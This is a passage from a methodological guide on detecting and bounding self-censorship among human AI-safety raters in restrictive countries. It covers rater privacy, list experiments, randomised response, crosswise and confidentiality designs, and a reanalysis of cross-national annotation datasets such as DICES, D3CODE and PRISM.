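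Ordinary raters probably misreport less often than the highest rates suggest. Undercounting may have inflated those rates, and rating someone else's joke may feel safer than declaring one's own loyalty. But research from 2026 suggests that even subtle signs of digital surveillance can stop people from expressing political opinions, and raters may know that the company logs every answer.

For political items in a closed autocracy such as China, a bias of 0 to 25 points seems a plausible starting assumption, with about 10 as a middle value. Where rulers face competitive elections, 0 to 15 points may be more realistic. If most raters are likely to hold the risky opinion, the upper limit should be much higher, perhaps 45 points. These ranges are judgments based on political surveys. They cover only the size of the bias, because its direction depends on which answer is safe for each item.

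The surveys give no good reason for a narrower range on religion and sexuality. A project could use the estimates for political questions for countries with serious penalties, and include zero in the range because raters who report harm may sincerely see it.

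## Test for concealment in a rating project without endangering raters

These ranges come from political surveys, so a project may want to measure concealment among its own raters. To do so, it must ask people in a restrictive jurisdiction to reveal, in disguised form, an opinion they have reason to hide. If the disguise fails, the project will have created the evidence its raters feared. It should first protect them, then check whether it has enough raters to learn anything, and then choose a method.

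### Reduce the risk first

Before recruiting, the team should list its planned analyses and ask raters only for the information those analyses need, because data that was never collected can't be leaked or seized. Country is usually necessary, but religion and sexual orientation rarely are. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) points out that knowing more about annotators is sometimes irrelevant and may violate their privacy. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that questions about people's online preferences were very useful for predicting their ratings, and less invasive than a long demographic questionnaire. In a country that blocks foreign news sites, though, a question about favourite websites could be as risky as one about religion.

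A project can pay its raters without linking their names to their answers. The ratings database can identify each rater by a random code. When a rater finishes a batch, the software issues a one-time completion code to enter in the payment system, which then records who did the work but not what they answered. Exact times can still link payments to answers, for instance if only one batch arrived at 14:31 and only one person claimed payment at 14:32. It is safer to store dates without times and pay everyone on the same day. None of this helps if the vendor keeps its own logs, as the draft Chinese annotation standard requires.

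Raters should also be able to skip any item without losing pay or accuracy points. They may reasonably doubt such an offer. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 94% of crowd workers had done work that a client rejected or didn't pay for. Paying by the hour makes the promise easier to believe than paying by the item.

A rater who skips only the ten items about the president reveals that something about them worried her. The software could withhold a random tenth of the items from each rater and record skipped and withheld items in the same way, so that a gap in her record would prove little. The project could still estimate how many people skipped an item, because it would know how many people it had withheld that item from.

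Finally, the project should tell raters truthfully who can see their answers. A rater who believes a false promise of complete anonymity may take a risk she never agreed to, even though the promise could reduce sensitivity bias, which depends on what raters believe. A notice might tell her that her supervisor can see her answers for a week, that the client receives them without her name, and that a court could order the company to hand over whatever it still holds.

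The team can then check what raters understood. Blair and colleagues note that Afrobarometer ends its interviews by asking people who they think sent the interviewer. A rating project could ask, "Who do you think could find out how you answered?" This measures one factor that makes concealment likely, without asking for anyone's opinion of a sensitive item. The replies also need protection, because an answer such as "the police" is itself revealing.

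### Decide what to publish

Raters need to know before they start whether the project will publish their answers. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) distinguishes four levels of detail in published datasets. The last column of the table adds how each level could expose a rater.

| What the project publishes | What researchers can study | How it could expose a rater |
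|---|---|---|
| One final label per item | The majority view | Readers may guess her answer if there were very few raters |
| The number of raters who gave each answer | How much raters disagreed | If everyone in her group agreed, her answer is known |
| Each rater's answers under a code | Which raters disagree consistently | A colleague who remembers a few of her answers can find the rest |
| Those answers with demographic details | Differences between groups | Her combination of details may be unique |

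The more detailed levels have scientific value. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority label in three datasets. On the task of spotting disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had very low agreement with the majority. In a sentiment dataset, White annotators agreed with the majority label more than Black annotators did. Neither finding would be visible in a file of only the final labels. Rater-level data would also let outsiders look for signs of concealment, such as a rater whose judgments become much stricter whenever religion comes up.

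The same sentiment dataset had 1,481 annotators, of whom two were Middle Eastern and only one had a non-binary gender identity. Anyone who knew that the non-binary annotator had taken part could find all their answers, even if a code replaced their name. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for anonymising text, explains that the risk of identification depends on rare values and on combinations of values. A 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one. Five age bands, two genders, four religions and six regions make 240 possible combinations, so in a pool of 120 raters, many would be the only person with theirs.

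Researchers already publish data showing which annotator gave which label. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) brings together eight public datasets of this kind, one of which also records whether the annotator is a Muslim immigrant. *A View From Somewhere* (2023) released each annotator's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity with their consent, after replacing their platform IDs with random ones. Those annotators were judging how similar faces looked, so consent may have been enough. Consent protects a rater much less when the items concern blasphemy or the head of state. She may agree because she needs the job, the law may change later, and nobody can recall the data once others have downloaded it.

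For raters in restrictive jurisdictions, a sensible default is to publish only the number of "yes", "no" and "unsure" answers per item and country. The project should leave out any figure based on fewer than about ten raters, or on raters who all gave the same answer. It can describe the make-up of the pool in a separate table, as Denton and colleagues suggest. Researchers with a good reason could apply for rater-level data with religion and sexual orientation removed. If the authorities could seize this data too, the project should delete it after the analysis.

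### Turn a harm item into a list experiment

A project might have 120 raters in a country that punishes gay sex. The item is a chatbot's kind advice to a young man who says he is gay, and the risky rating is "No, not harmful". In a list experiment, the project shows half the raters three other replies and the other half those three plus the advice, and asks everyone how many are harmful. It then compares the resulting estimate of the share who consider the advice harmful with the share who called it harmful when they rated it on its own.

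One of the three other replies should be something nearly everyone finds harmful, such as instructions for emptying a neighbour's bank account, so that few raters have to expose their view by answering "none". The remaining two should be replies that opposite kinds of people object to. One could tell a user with a mild fever to go to hospital at once, and the other could tell a similar user to wait a week. Few raters will object to both, so the counts will vary less and the estimate will be more precise.

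Raters must never judge these three replies individually elsewhere in the project. If they did, anyone with both sets of records could subtract a rater's known answers from her count and work out what she thought of the advice.

Artificial deflation and fear would both put the list estimate below the direct ratings on this item, so the project also needs a placebo list that replaces the advice with a reply on a harmless but divisive subject, such as skipping breakfast.

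A list experiment also assumes that people count the sensitive item honestly and that its presence doesn't change how they judge the other items. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (An and Liu, 2020) tested list experiments from five published articles and found that most violated the method's basic assumptions.

### Work out whether there are enough raters

Even a well-designed list experiment may be too imprecise to use. Blair and colleagues give the variance of its estimate when half the people see each list:

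variance = [π*(1 − π*) + 4 V(Y₀) + 4 cov(Y₀, D*)] / (N − 1)

N is the number of people and π* is the true share who hold the sensitive view. V(Y₀) is the variance of the count on the shorter list, and cov(Y₀, D*) is the covariance between that count and the sensitive view. Across the studies they collected, the variance averaged 0.75 and the covariance averaged 0.025. If π* is 0.5, the numerator is 0.25 + 3 + 0.1 = 3.35.

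With 2,000 people, the standard error is the square root of 3.35/1,999, or 4.1 percentage points. With 120 raters it is about 17 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 33 points either way. If 40% of the raters found the advice harmful, the estimate from the list could be 10% or 70%.

A direct question asked of the same 120 raters has a standard error of less than 5 percentage points, so even with moderate bias it may be closer to the truth than a list estimate. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 people, a list gives the better estimate only if the bias in the direct question is above 5.5 points. By the same formulas, the threshold for 120 raters is about 16 points. Detecting a bias takes even more people. A study of 1,000 has an 80% chance of detecting it only if the bias is at least 16 points.

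In a double list experiment, every rater answers two lists with different ordinary replies, and the software adds the advice to one of them at random. This roughly halves the variance, cutting the standard error for 120 raters from 17 points to 12. If well-chosen ordinary replies reduced V(Y₀) from 0.75 to 0.25, even a single list would have a standard error of about 11 points.

The project can also use the direct ratings it already has. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (Aronow, Coppock and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that accepts the answers of people who admit to the risky view and uses the list only for everyone else. Suppose 55% of raters call the advice harmful when asked directly, and the list suggests that 73% of those raters mean it. The estimated share of all raters who think the advice is harmful is then 0.55 × 0.73,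 or about 40%. In the studies that Blair and colleagues cite, this approach reduced the variance of the estimates by 12% to 50%.

The method assumes that nobody falsely claims the risky view, but a rater might do so to follow a tolerant client's guidelines. The project can partly check this assumption by looking at raters who directly called the advice harmless. If they meant it, adding the advice to the list shouldn't change the average number of replies they count as harmful. The method also requires the project to link each rater's direct answers to her list answers, at least under a code, which makes her easier to identify.

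### Repeating lists across many items

Safety raters judge hundreds of items, so a project could give each of them 16 lists, each with a different sensitive reply. If the software randomly reassigns raters for each list, much of the noise averages out. With 120 raters, the standard error of the average across the 16 items would be about 4 to 6 points, depending on how closely a rater's views on the items are related. The project could then detect an average bias of roughly 12 to 17 points.

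The 16 items must all have the same safe answer, or opposite biases will cancel. The project can learn little about any single item from the result. Undercounting lowers every estimate, so averaging won't remove it, and the project would need a similar number of placebo lists. Each rater would then have to read about 112 replies, and tired raters count carelessly. No rater should see the same list both with and without its sensitive reply, because subtracting one count from the other would reveal her view.

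An and Liu propose asking everyone at least three related questions directly and using a statistical model to infer the hidden view from the pattern of answers. Using American survey data, they estimated that 28.8% of non-heterosexual respondents had said they were heterosexual. The model assumes that, among people with the same hidden view and background, the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another. But a frightened rater would probably give the safe answer to every question, and the model could misclassify her as someone who sincerely disapproves.

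### Randomised response

Small pools can get more precise results from randomised response, in which chance determines some of the answers. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, reproduces the instructions from a Nigerian survey about militants. Each respondent rolled a die out of the interviewer's sight and had to answer "no" on a 1, "yes" on a 6, and truthfully on any other number.

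A project could use the same rules with the question "Do you find this reply acceptable?" One-sixth of the raters say "yes" because of the die, and two-thirds answer for themselves. This gives

true share = 1.5 × (observed share − 1/6)

If 68 of 120 raters say "yes", the observed share is 56.7% and the estimated true share is 60%. The standard error is about 7 points if everyone follows the die instructions. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) provides free software and power calculations for this and related designs.

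The die protects raters less than it seems to. *Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* (2013) discusses "revealing probabilities", which measure how likely a person is to have the sensitive trait given their answer. If 60% of raters accept the reply, a rater who says "yes" has an 88% chance of being one of them. She can still attribute her answer to the die, but a hostile official may find 88% convincing enough.

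The method fails when raters disobey the die. A frightened rater who rolls a 6 may refuse to say "yes", because she would be claiming a dangerous opinion she may not hold. If a fifth of the raters always said "no", the estimate would fall from 60% to 43%. To detect this, the project can include a reply that nobody would accept. About 20 of the 120 raters should still say "yes" to it because they rolled a 6. If only eight do, some are ignoring the die. The check may miss people who disobey only on the dangerous question. Raters should use a real die, because they may suspect that the software records the rolls of a virtual one.

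### A test against a real vote

Researchers can rarely check these methods against the truth, but a 2011 referendum in Mississippi made it possible. Voters rejected an amendment declaring that life begins at conception, although a poll the day before had suggested it would pass. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, telephoned 2,655 people who had voted in that election in 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly high. They then compared each method's estimates with the official results.

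| Method | Gave no answer | Average error in the estimated "no" vote |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 19% | 24 points too low |
| List experiment | About 2% | 15 points too low |
| Endorsement experiment | Under 1% | 7 points too high |
| Randomised response | 13% | 4 points too high |

Randomised response came closest, though the rules confused some people or made them uncomfortable. In a practice round, respondents had to say "yes" if their coin landed on heads or if they had voted. All of them had voted, but about 8% said "no". When the interviewer asked how the coin had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads. Allowing for people who might have said "heads" without tossing a coin lowered the estimate of the "no" vote to 55%, compared with the true figure of 65%. The list experiment failed a statistical test of its assumptions, which may partly explain its poor result.

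These were American voters who probably worried about disapproval rather than prison. Zhou (2019) reports that in Nigeria, a more dangerous setting, direct questions gave an estimate below 10% for the share of civilians who collaborated with militants, while indirect methods gave 26%. Nobody knows the true figure, so the higher estimate is not necessarily more accurate.

### Endorsement experiments

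An endorsement experiment measures opinion on a sensitive subject without asking about it. In Mississippi, half the respondents rated the state's governor, and the other half rated him after hearing that he had campaigned for the amendment. The researchers took a lower rating from the second half as a sign of opposition to the amendment.

A rating project could show every rater a reply recommending free school meals, and tell half of them that a gay rights group supports the idea. If those raters judge the reply more harmful than the others do, they may dislike the group. The method's main advantage is that no individual answer shows what a rater thinks of the group.

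But the method assumes that the question still feels harmless once researchers add the group's name. In a country where approving of such a group is risky, a frightened rater may mark the reply as harmful for the same reason she hides her opinions elsewhere. More skipped and unsure answers in the version with the name would be a warning sign. The estimates are also noisy. In Mississippi, their standard errors were about twice as large as those for randomised response, and researchers recommend several questions for each subject. The method measures attitudes to a group rather than the harmfulness of a particular reply, so it suits harm ratings less well than the other methods.

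### The crosswise method

The crosswise method does without a die. Atsusaka and Stevenson (2020), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, illustrate it with a study of corruption in Costa Rica. People read two statements: that they would bribe a police officer to avoid a traffic fine, and that their mother was born in October, November or December. They then said whether both or neither were true, or exactly one. If p is the known share of people for whom the harmless statement is true,

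true share = (share answering "both or neither" + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.25 and 65% of raters answer "both or neither", the estimate is (0.65 + 0.25 − 1) / (−0.5), or 20%. With 120 raters, the standard error is about 9 percentage points when opinion and answers are evenly split. Neither answer is obviously safe, so a frightened rater has less reason to lie than she does in a survey that uses a die.

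The mother's birthday is a poor choice if the rater fears the state, because officials may have it on file and could use it to decode her answer. A statement about the last digit of a friend's telephone number might be safer, as long as the rater picks the friend herself and tells nobody whom she picked.

The main problem is careless answering. Atsusaka and Stevenson cite estimates that between 12% and 30% of people answer crosswise questions more or less at random, which pulls the result towards 50%. If the true share is 5% and a fifth of people answer at random, the method reports 14%. Höglinger and Diekmann (2016), in *Evaluating Sensitive Question Techniques*, found that one version of the method produced a substantial number of false positives, people wrongly counted as having the sensitive trait. Earlier studies missed this because they assumed a higher estimate must be more accurate.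 Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the "More-is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, raise the same concern about list experiments.

This makes successful results hard to interpret. In *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, Schnell and Thomas compared crosswise and direct estimates for 141 items and found an average difference of 4.88. If that figure is in percentage points, random answers from a tenth of the respondents could produce a gap of this size for a rare trait, even if nobody answered more honestly. *Controlling social desirability bias*, a study of Islamophobia on campus, also found a higher estimate with an extended version of the method, but its data could not show whether honesty or carelessness caused the increase.

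Atsusaka and Stevenson correct for careless answers with an anchor question, a second crosswise question about something sensitive whose true share is known. If the true share is zero but the estimate is 10%, about a fifth of people are answering at random. A result of 58% on the real question then becomes (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 60%. The correction assumes that people are equally careless on both questions. The correction matters less for items on which raters are evenly divided, because random answers hardly move an estimate near 50%.

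### Asking what the neighbours would say

A project can also ask raters how many of ten neighbours would find the advice to the young man harmful. This seems safer than asking for their own opinion. Some raters will answer with their own view in mind, but others will describe what people say in public. If everyone in a town hides their tolerance, every resident may honestly report that the neighbours are intolerant, and the answers will reproduce the falsification the project was trying to detect.

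It is more useful to ask raters both how many of the ten would tell an official that the advice is harmful and how many would tell a close friend. If raters answer eight for the official and four for the friend, they believe that people in their town conceal their views. This doesn't show how many raters conceal their own views, but a project can use it to decide which items to examine more closely. If raters give the same pair of numbers for every item, including harmless ones, they probably haven't thought about the question.

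### Varying the protection at random

In a confidentiality experiment, all raters answer the usual rating question, but the project randomly gives half of them stronger protection and tells them about it. It then compares the two groups' ratings. For example, it could delete the link between names and answers on the same day for one group and after a month for the other. What the project tells each group must be true, and both groups need the basic safeguards. A project should never make raters feel more exposed to see how they react.

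Comparing sensitive items with harmless ones removes any general difference between the groups:

effect = (S₁ − S₀) − (H₁ − H₀)

S and H are the shares of "harmful" ratings on sensitive and harmless items, and 1 marks the group with stronger protection. Suppose that group rates 46% of the sensitive items as harmful and the other group rates 55%, while for harmless items the shares are 30% and 31%. The effect is −9 − (−1), or −8 points. For a single item and 120 raters, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 9 points. Averaging over many items reduces this error, but only to a limited extent because raters respond differently to the subject.

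The experiment works only if raters believe the stronger promise. If they distrust both notices, the experiment will show no effect even if they are frightened, so a null result is weak evidence that they are answering honestly. A long promise may also alarm raters by reminding them that there is something to fear, which would probably lead to more skipped or unsure answers in the protected group, but only on sensitive items. Raters in the same office may also compare notices. In that case, the project should give everyone in an office the same notice, although this leaves far fewer independent units.

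The table compares standard errors, in percentage points, when opinion is evenly divided and everyone follows the instructions. It leaves out endorsement experiments because they don't measure a share directly.

| Method, for one item | 120 raters | 2,000 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Randomised response, with 1 and 6 forced | 6.8 | 1.7 |
| Crosswise method, with p = 0.25 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
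| Confidentiality experiment | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| Double list experiment | 11.9 | 2.9 |
| Single list experiment | 16.8 | 4.1 |

For a pool of about 120 raters, a confidentiality experiment across many items is probably the best first test. It uses ratings the project needs anyway, so raters don't have to give any new opinions, and it improves protection for some of them. Randomised response is more precise on a single important item, if a practice round shows that people follow the die roll. List experiments make more sense with a thousand raters or more.

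### When not to test

A project should not run a test if it can't keep its promises to the raters. Where the law or the vendor requires logs that trace each answer to a person, even a randomised answer is recorded under the rater's name. The project also should not run the test if a foreign client would need official permission to ask the questions and raters would assume the government was reading their replies.

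Very small pools are also unsuitable. With 30 raters, randomised response has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the project would put people at risk for a result too imprecise to change any decision. The project should decide in advance what it would do differently if the bias turned out to be large, and it has no reason to test if it would do nothing differently.

Hiding individual answers doesn't protect the group. Suppose a project reports that 60% of the raters at a named company privately accept homosexuality. No one can tell which raters these are, but every rater there comes under suspicion, and so does the local manager who allowed the test. Before the project starts, its organizers should agree not to name vendors, cities or small national pools.

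Local staff and a lawyer should review the questions first, and a few people from the country who live abroad can try them out. If these testers ask who is behind the study or want their answers deleted, the project should treat that as a reason to stop. It can still run a test with volunteers abroad, although emigrants may hold different views and have less to fear. Alternatively, it can remove the most dangerous items, or keep the ordinary ratings and state that it does not know how sincere they are.

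## Check a published cross-national dataset and bound the gap between countries

Someone using a published dataset can't run these tests because the raters are no longer available, but can still check whether a gap between countries looks like concealment and estimate how much concealment would be needed to produce the gap. The meta-analysis by Saakyan and colleagues is a good place to start because it reanalyses all eight datasets that met its criteria.

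Adding cultural zones to the demographic models improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, but the effect was modest. Across all eight, it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by an average of 4.6%. According to the paper's text, three datasets have more than ten countries, but the appendix lists five if either country of birth or country of residence qualifies.

### Who rated what, and where

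Five of the datasets are the most useful for studying concealment.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Where they came from | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Chatbot replies | 252 | United States and India, by residence | Safe, unsure, unsafe |
| D3CODE | Social media comments in English | 4,309 | 21 countries, by residence | Five-point scale |
| PRISM | Their own conversations with chatbots | 1,303 | 69 countries of birth, 34 of residence | Score out of 100 |
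| CREHate | English posts that might be hateful | 1,039 | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States, by nationality | Harmful, not harmful, unsure |
| Severity study | 66 kinds of harmful content | 1,416 | Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam, by residence | Five-point scale |

The DICES figure comes from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which combined three rounds of rating by paid contractors. Indian raters took part only in the first two rounds. The other figures are the numbers of raters in the reanalysis.

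Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, describe how they collected the D3CODE ratings. They recruited at least 450 people in each of eight regions, all of whom reported reading and writing English well. Each person rated 40 comments, five of them quality checks, on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". About 40% of the comments mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. The researchers did not ask whether raters were non-binary, because collecting that information would be unsafe for annotators in many countries. Collecting raters' judgments of comments about gay people might call for similar caution.

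Participants in PRISM rated only their own conversations, so raters in different countries never judged the same text. Someone who is afraid to discuss the president may never raise the subject with the chatbot, and then she has nothing to conceal when she rates the reply. Her silence would make the data look less contentious even if all her ratings were honest.

### What the 10% figure counts

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many items a project would wrongly label safe if it left out raters from one part of the world. They used Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's cultural map, which divides countries into four quadrants along two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of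 gay people and a desire for a say in politics.

Suppose that n raters from quadrant q judge item i and k of them call it unsafe. The researchers calculated the probability that most people in the quadrant would call it unsafe:

H_iq = P(θ_iq > 0.5), where θ_iq follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution

Here θ_iq is the unknown share of the quadrant that finds the item unsafe, and the Beta distribution describes which values of that share are plausible given the ratings. They then multiplied H_iq by the probability that every other quadrant would call the item safe:

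S_iq = H_iq × Π(1 − H_iq′)

They called an item culturally sensitive if S was above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant. In most of the six datasets where this test was possible, about 10% of items met it. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the average fell to about 3%.

A few false answers can change an item's status. Suppose two quadrants have five raters each, and four raters in the first and one in the second call a reply unsafe. The values of H are then 0.89 and 0.11, and S is 0.89 × 0.89, or 0.79. If one of the four called the reply unsafe only because that was the safer answer to give, the honest count is three and S is 0.59, which passes the looser threshold but not the stricter one. If two of them did, S is 0.31 and the item isn't culturally sensitive under either threshold.

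The quadrant with traditional and survival values matters most. It contains India and most of the countries in the map's African-Islamic zone, including several restrictive jurisdictions. Items that only raters in this quadrant found unsafe made up 289 of the 485 culturally sensitive items in D3CODE and 107 of the 130 in DICES. If these raters often mark items as harmful out of fear, the 10% figure is too high.

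But the same pattern appears in DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images whose raters all lived in Britain or the United States. Raters born in countries from this quadrant accounted for 85 of its 123 culturally sensitive items. They had much less reason to fear the laws of their birth countries, so the pattern can evidently arise without local legal pressure.

Individual items can be just as ambiguous. One CREHate post congratulated Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it harmful, but only one of five from the secular, survival quadrant did. The five were probably Singaporean, given the nationalities in the dataset. Singapore repealed its ban on sex between men only in 2022, and a nervous rater might have thought it safer not to object. She might also have agreed with the post, and five raters are too few to tell which.

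### Look for missing countries

It helps to list the countries where raters lived before interpreting a comparison. D3CODE covers restrictive jurisdictions unusually well, with raters in China, Egypt, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Neither D3CODE nor the severity study has raters in Iran, Pakistan, Russia or Saudi Arabia.

The analysis can drop more countries. Saakyan and colleagues excluded some raters, apparently because their countries had no assigned cultural zone. PRISM lost people born in Afghanistan, Cuba and Sudan, and DIVE lost people born in Cuba, Kuwait, Sudan, Syria and the United Arab Emirates. D3CODE lost residents of the Emirates, and the models cover 4,075 of its 4,309 raters. If the missing 234 all lived in the Emirates, the analysis may have lost up to half of D3CODE's Arab region, which consisted of Egypt, Qatar and the Emirates.

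A dataset can also include a country but have too few raters from it to support a conclusion. Only 12 of PRISM's 1,303 raters described themselves as Middle Eastern. Raters born in the African-Islamic zone scored replies 0.84 points more harmful out of 100 than those born in English-speaking countries, but the 95% interval ran from −3.7 to 5.4. After adjusting for demographics, the estimate was 2.85, with an interval from −2.2 to 8.0.

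A more complex model gives an estimate of 1.95 for the same zone, with an interval from −20.6 to 24.5. This model lets the effects of ethnicity, age and gender vary between zones, so the figure describes only its reference group of white millennial men. PRISM probably has very few such men from that zone. The interval is wide enough to include either a large sincere difference or a large bias, so the lack of a significant gap doesn't show that the raters agree.

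Analysts should also look at countries separately where they can. In D3CODE, the African-Islamic zone appears to combine Egypt and Qatar with Ghana and Nigeria, whose laws are quite different. Davani and colleagues found that raters in Egypt gave comments an average offensiveness score above 1.2, while raters in China averaged below 0.6, the lowest of any country. Both countries punish political speech, so restrictive laws evidently don't raise harm ratings everywhere. As noted earlier, the safe answer depends on the item, and English-language comments about religion and sexuality probably raised few of the subjects that worry Chinese raters most.

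### Find out whether "country" means birth or residence

A woman born and raised in Cairo who now rates chatbots in London lives under British law. If an analyst classifies her by birth, she counts as an Egyptian rater, and her ratings may make raters in Egypt look more candid than they are. Classifying a British-born rater in Cairo the same way may make raters in Britain look less candid than they are.

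Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth or longest residence to country of current residence, because a recent immigrant may not yet have absorbed local values. That makes sense for studying culture. Current residence is usually better for studying legal exposure, although some governments prosecute citizens for things they said abroad or pressure their families at home.

The statistical case for basing zones on birth rather than residence is weak. In PRISM, the researchers compared models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalises complexity. Lower scores are better. The model scored 59,498.5 with zones based on birth, 59,501.6 with zones based on residence and 59,505.8 with no zones, so birth scored only about three points better than residence. In NLPositionality, a hate speech dataset, the model based on longest residence scored less than one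 point better than the one based on current residence, and both scored worse than the model without zones.

Raters who live outside their country of birth are the most informative for studying concealment. If fear of the law explains high harm ratings, people should give lower ratings after they emigrate, whereas ratings explained by upbringing should change less.

The table uses the reanalysis to give a rough comparison of how much more harm raters from the African-Islamic zone reported than raters from English-speaking countries. The gaps are not adjusted for demographics. The datasets use different scales, so the last column divides each gap by the standard deviation between raters in that dataset, calculated from the published variances.

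| Dataset | How researchers assigned the zone | Gap on the dataset's own scale | 95% interval | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | Residence | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Severity study | Residence | 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.48 | 0.52 |
| DIVE | Birth, with all raters living in Britain or the United States | 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.48 | 0.56 |

Emigrants in DIVE differed from other raters by about as much as residents did in D3CODE and the severity study. This is weak evidence against fear of local law as the main cause of the average gap, because DIVE's raters judged images while the others judged comments or descriptions of harmful content. Adjusting for age, gender and ethnicity also reduced DIVE's gap to 0.18, and D3CODE can't be adjusted the same way because it has no data on ethnicity.

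People who emigrate also differ from people who stay. Some leave because they are gay, belong to a religious minority or oppose the government, and they may have been more tolerant than their neighbours before they left. Others leave to study or to earn more. If the emigrants were already more tolerant, residents would appear to be hiding tolerance even if they had all answered honestly.

Comparing the gap between residents and emigrants on sensitive items with the gap on ordinary ones is helpful. Suppose residents call 70% of replies about gay life harmful and emigrants call 45% harmful, while for replies about medical advice the figures are 40% and 35% (all figures are invented). The gap is 25 points for gay life and 5 for medical advice. The extra 20 points could reflect concealment, but they could equally arise because people who are more accepting of gay life are more likely to emigrate.

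A project that recruits emigrants itself can ask them when and why they moved. People who moved as children probably didn't choose to, which reduces the selection problem, but they grew up elsewhere and may have different values. Comparing Egyptians in Germany with Egyptians in Qatar may be more useful, since both groups emigrated but only the group in Qatar still lives under restrictive laws. However, the two groups may have left for different reasons.

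### Compare the "unsure" answers

An analyst can also check whether raters answer "Unsure" more often on sensitive items than on ordinary items that are about as hard to judge. Suppose raters in country A answer "Unsure" on 12% of sensitive items and 5% of comparable ordinary items, while the rates in country B are 6% and 4%. The excess is 7 percentage points in A and 2 in B, a difference of 5 points. As with nonresponse in political surveys, a small difference is only weak evidence that raters answered honestly.

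Published analyses often make this check impossible because they leave out the "unsure" ratings. Saakyan and colleagues dropped them from four datasets (DICES, DIVE, CREHate and NLPositionality). Their CREHate models use about 7% fewer ratings than the dataset contains, and most of the missing ratings were presumably "unsure". The missing ratings are enough to affect a comparison if many came from one country and concerned one subject.

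Homan and colleagues kept the unsure answers in DICES but combined each rater's answers about a conversation into a single verdict. The verdict was "unsafe" if she answered "unsafe" to any question, and "unsure" if she answered "unsure" to at least one question and "unsafe" to none. A rater who was unsure about political content but certain that the reply was biased therefore counts as "unsafe", and the verdict omits her unsure answer. The answers to the separate questions, which the DICES team collected, are therefore better for testing self-censorship.

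Coverage is a larger problem, because the four datasets with an "unsure" option have few raters living in restrictive jurisdictions. DIVE's raters lived in Britain or the United States, and 97% of NLPositionality's belonged to a single cultural zone. D3CODE covers far more restrictive countries, but the closest option in its data is "did not understand". About 4% of its ratings appear to have used that option, judging by the number Saakyan and colleagues excluded. Some raters may have chosen it to avoid a dangerous question, so its frequency is also worth comparing across subjects.

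In the severity study, only 104 of 48,964 ratings were blank. If raters often hid their opinions, they must have done so mostly by giving scores they didn't believe, not by skipping questions.

### Remember where the cultural map comes from

Countries' positions on the cultural map come from the World Values Survey, whose respondents may censor themselves too. The map's axes reflect attitudes to religion, authority, homosexuality and political participation, which are subjects that restrictive laws cover. If Egyptians tell interviewers that they are more devout or less tolerant than they are, Egypt will appear too far towards the traditional and survival ends of the map.

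This could create a misleading agreement between the map and the ratings. Suppose people in one country hide their tolerance from the survey's interviewers and from a rating company because they are afraid. The country would look traditional in the survey, and its raters would report a lot of harm. A researcher could then conclude that traditional values explain the ratings, although the same fear produced both the survey answers and the ratings.

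Bias in survey answers is probably a bigger problem for quadrants than for zones. A country's quadrant depends on whether its scores fall above or below zero, so a small bias could move a country near the line into a different group. Zones also reflect history, religion and economic conditions, which don't depend on what anyone tells an interviewer. If an important result relies on quadrants, an analyst can move the borderline countries into the neighboring quadrant and check whether the result holds. The analyst can also avoid the map by comparing countries directly or grouping them by their laws.

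In PRISM, the map's zones predicted harm ratings, but its axes did not. Raters born in Protestant Europe scored replies 4.7 points more harmful than raters born in English-speaking countries did. Fear of blasphemy laws is unlikely to explain that gap.

### Consider other reasons for the gap

Gaps between free countries show how much ratings can differ without much legal pressure. In D3CODE, raters in Latin America (Argentina, Brazil and Mexico) scored comments 0.29 points higher than raters in English-speaking countries, and raters in the African-Islamic zone scored them 0.30 points higher. All three Latin American countries allow same-sex couples to marry. In the severity study, ratings were 0.42 points higher in the Latin American zone (Brazil and the Philippines) than in the United States, and 0.36 points higher in the African-Islamic zone. Fear may still affect ratings of particular items,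 but ordinary differences between societies can produce average gaps this large.

Sincere moral beliefs probably explain part of the regional differences in ratings. Davani and colleagues gave their raters a questionnaire about moral values and found that concern for Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination) accounted for some of them. Someone whose Care score was one point above her country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. Individual differences explained 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. But a rater who exaggerates her piety in her ratings may exaggerate it in the questionnaire too.

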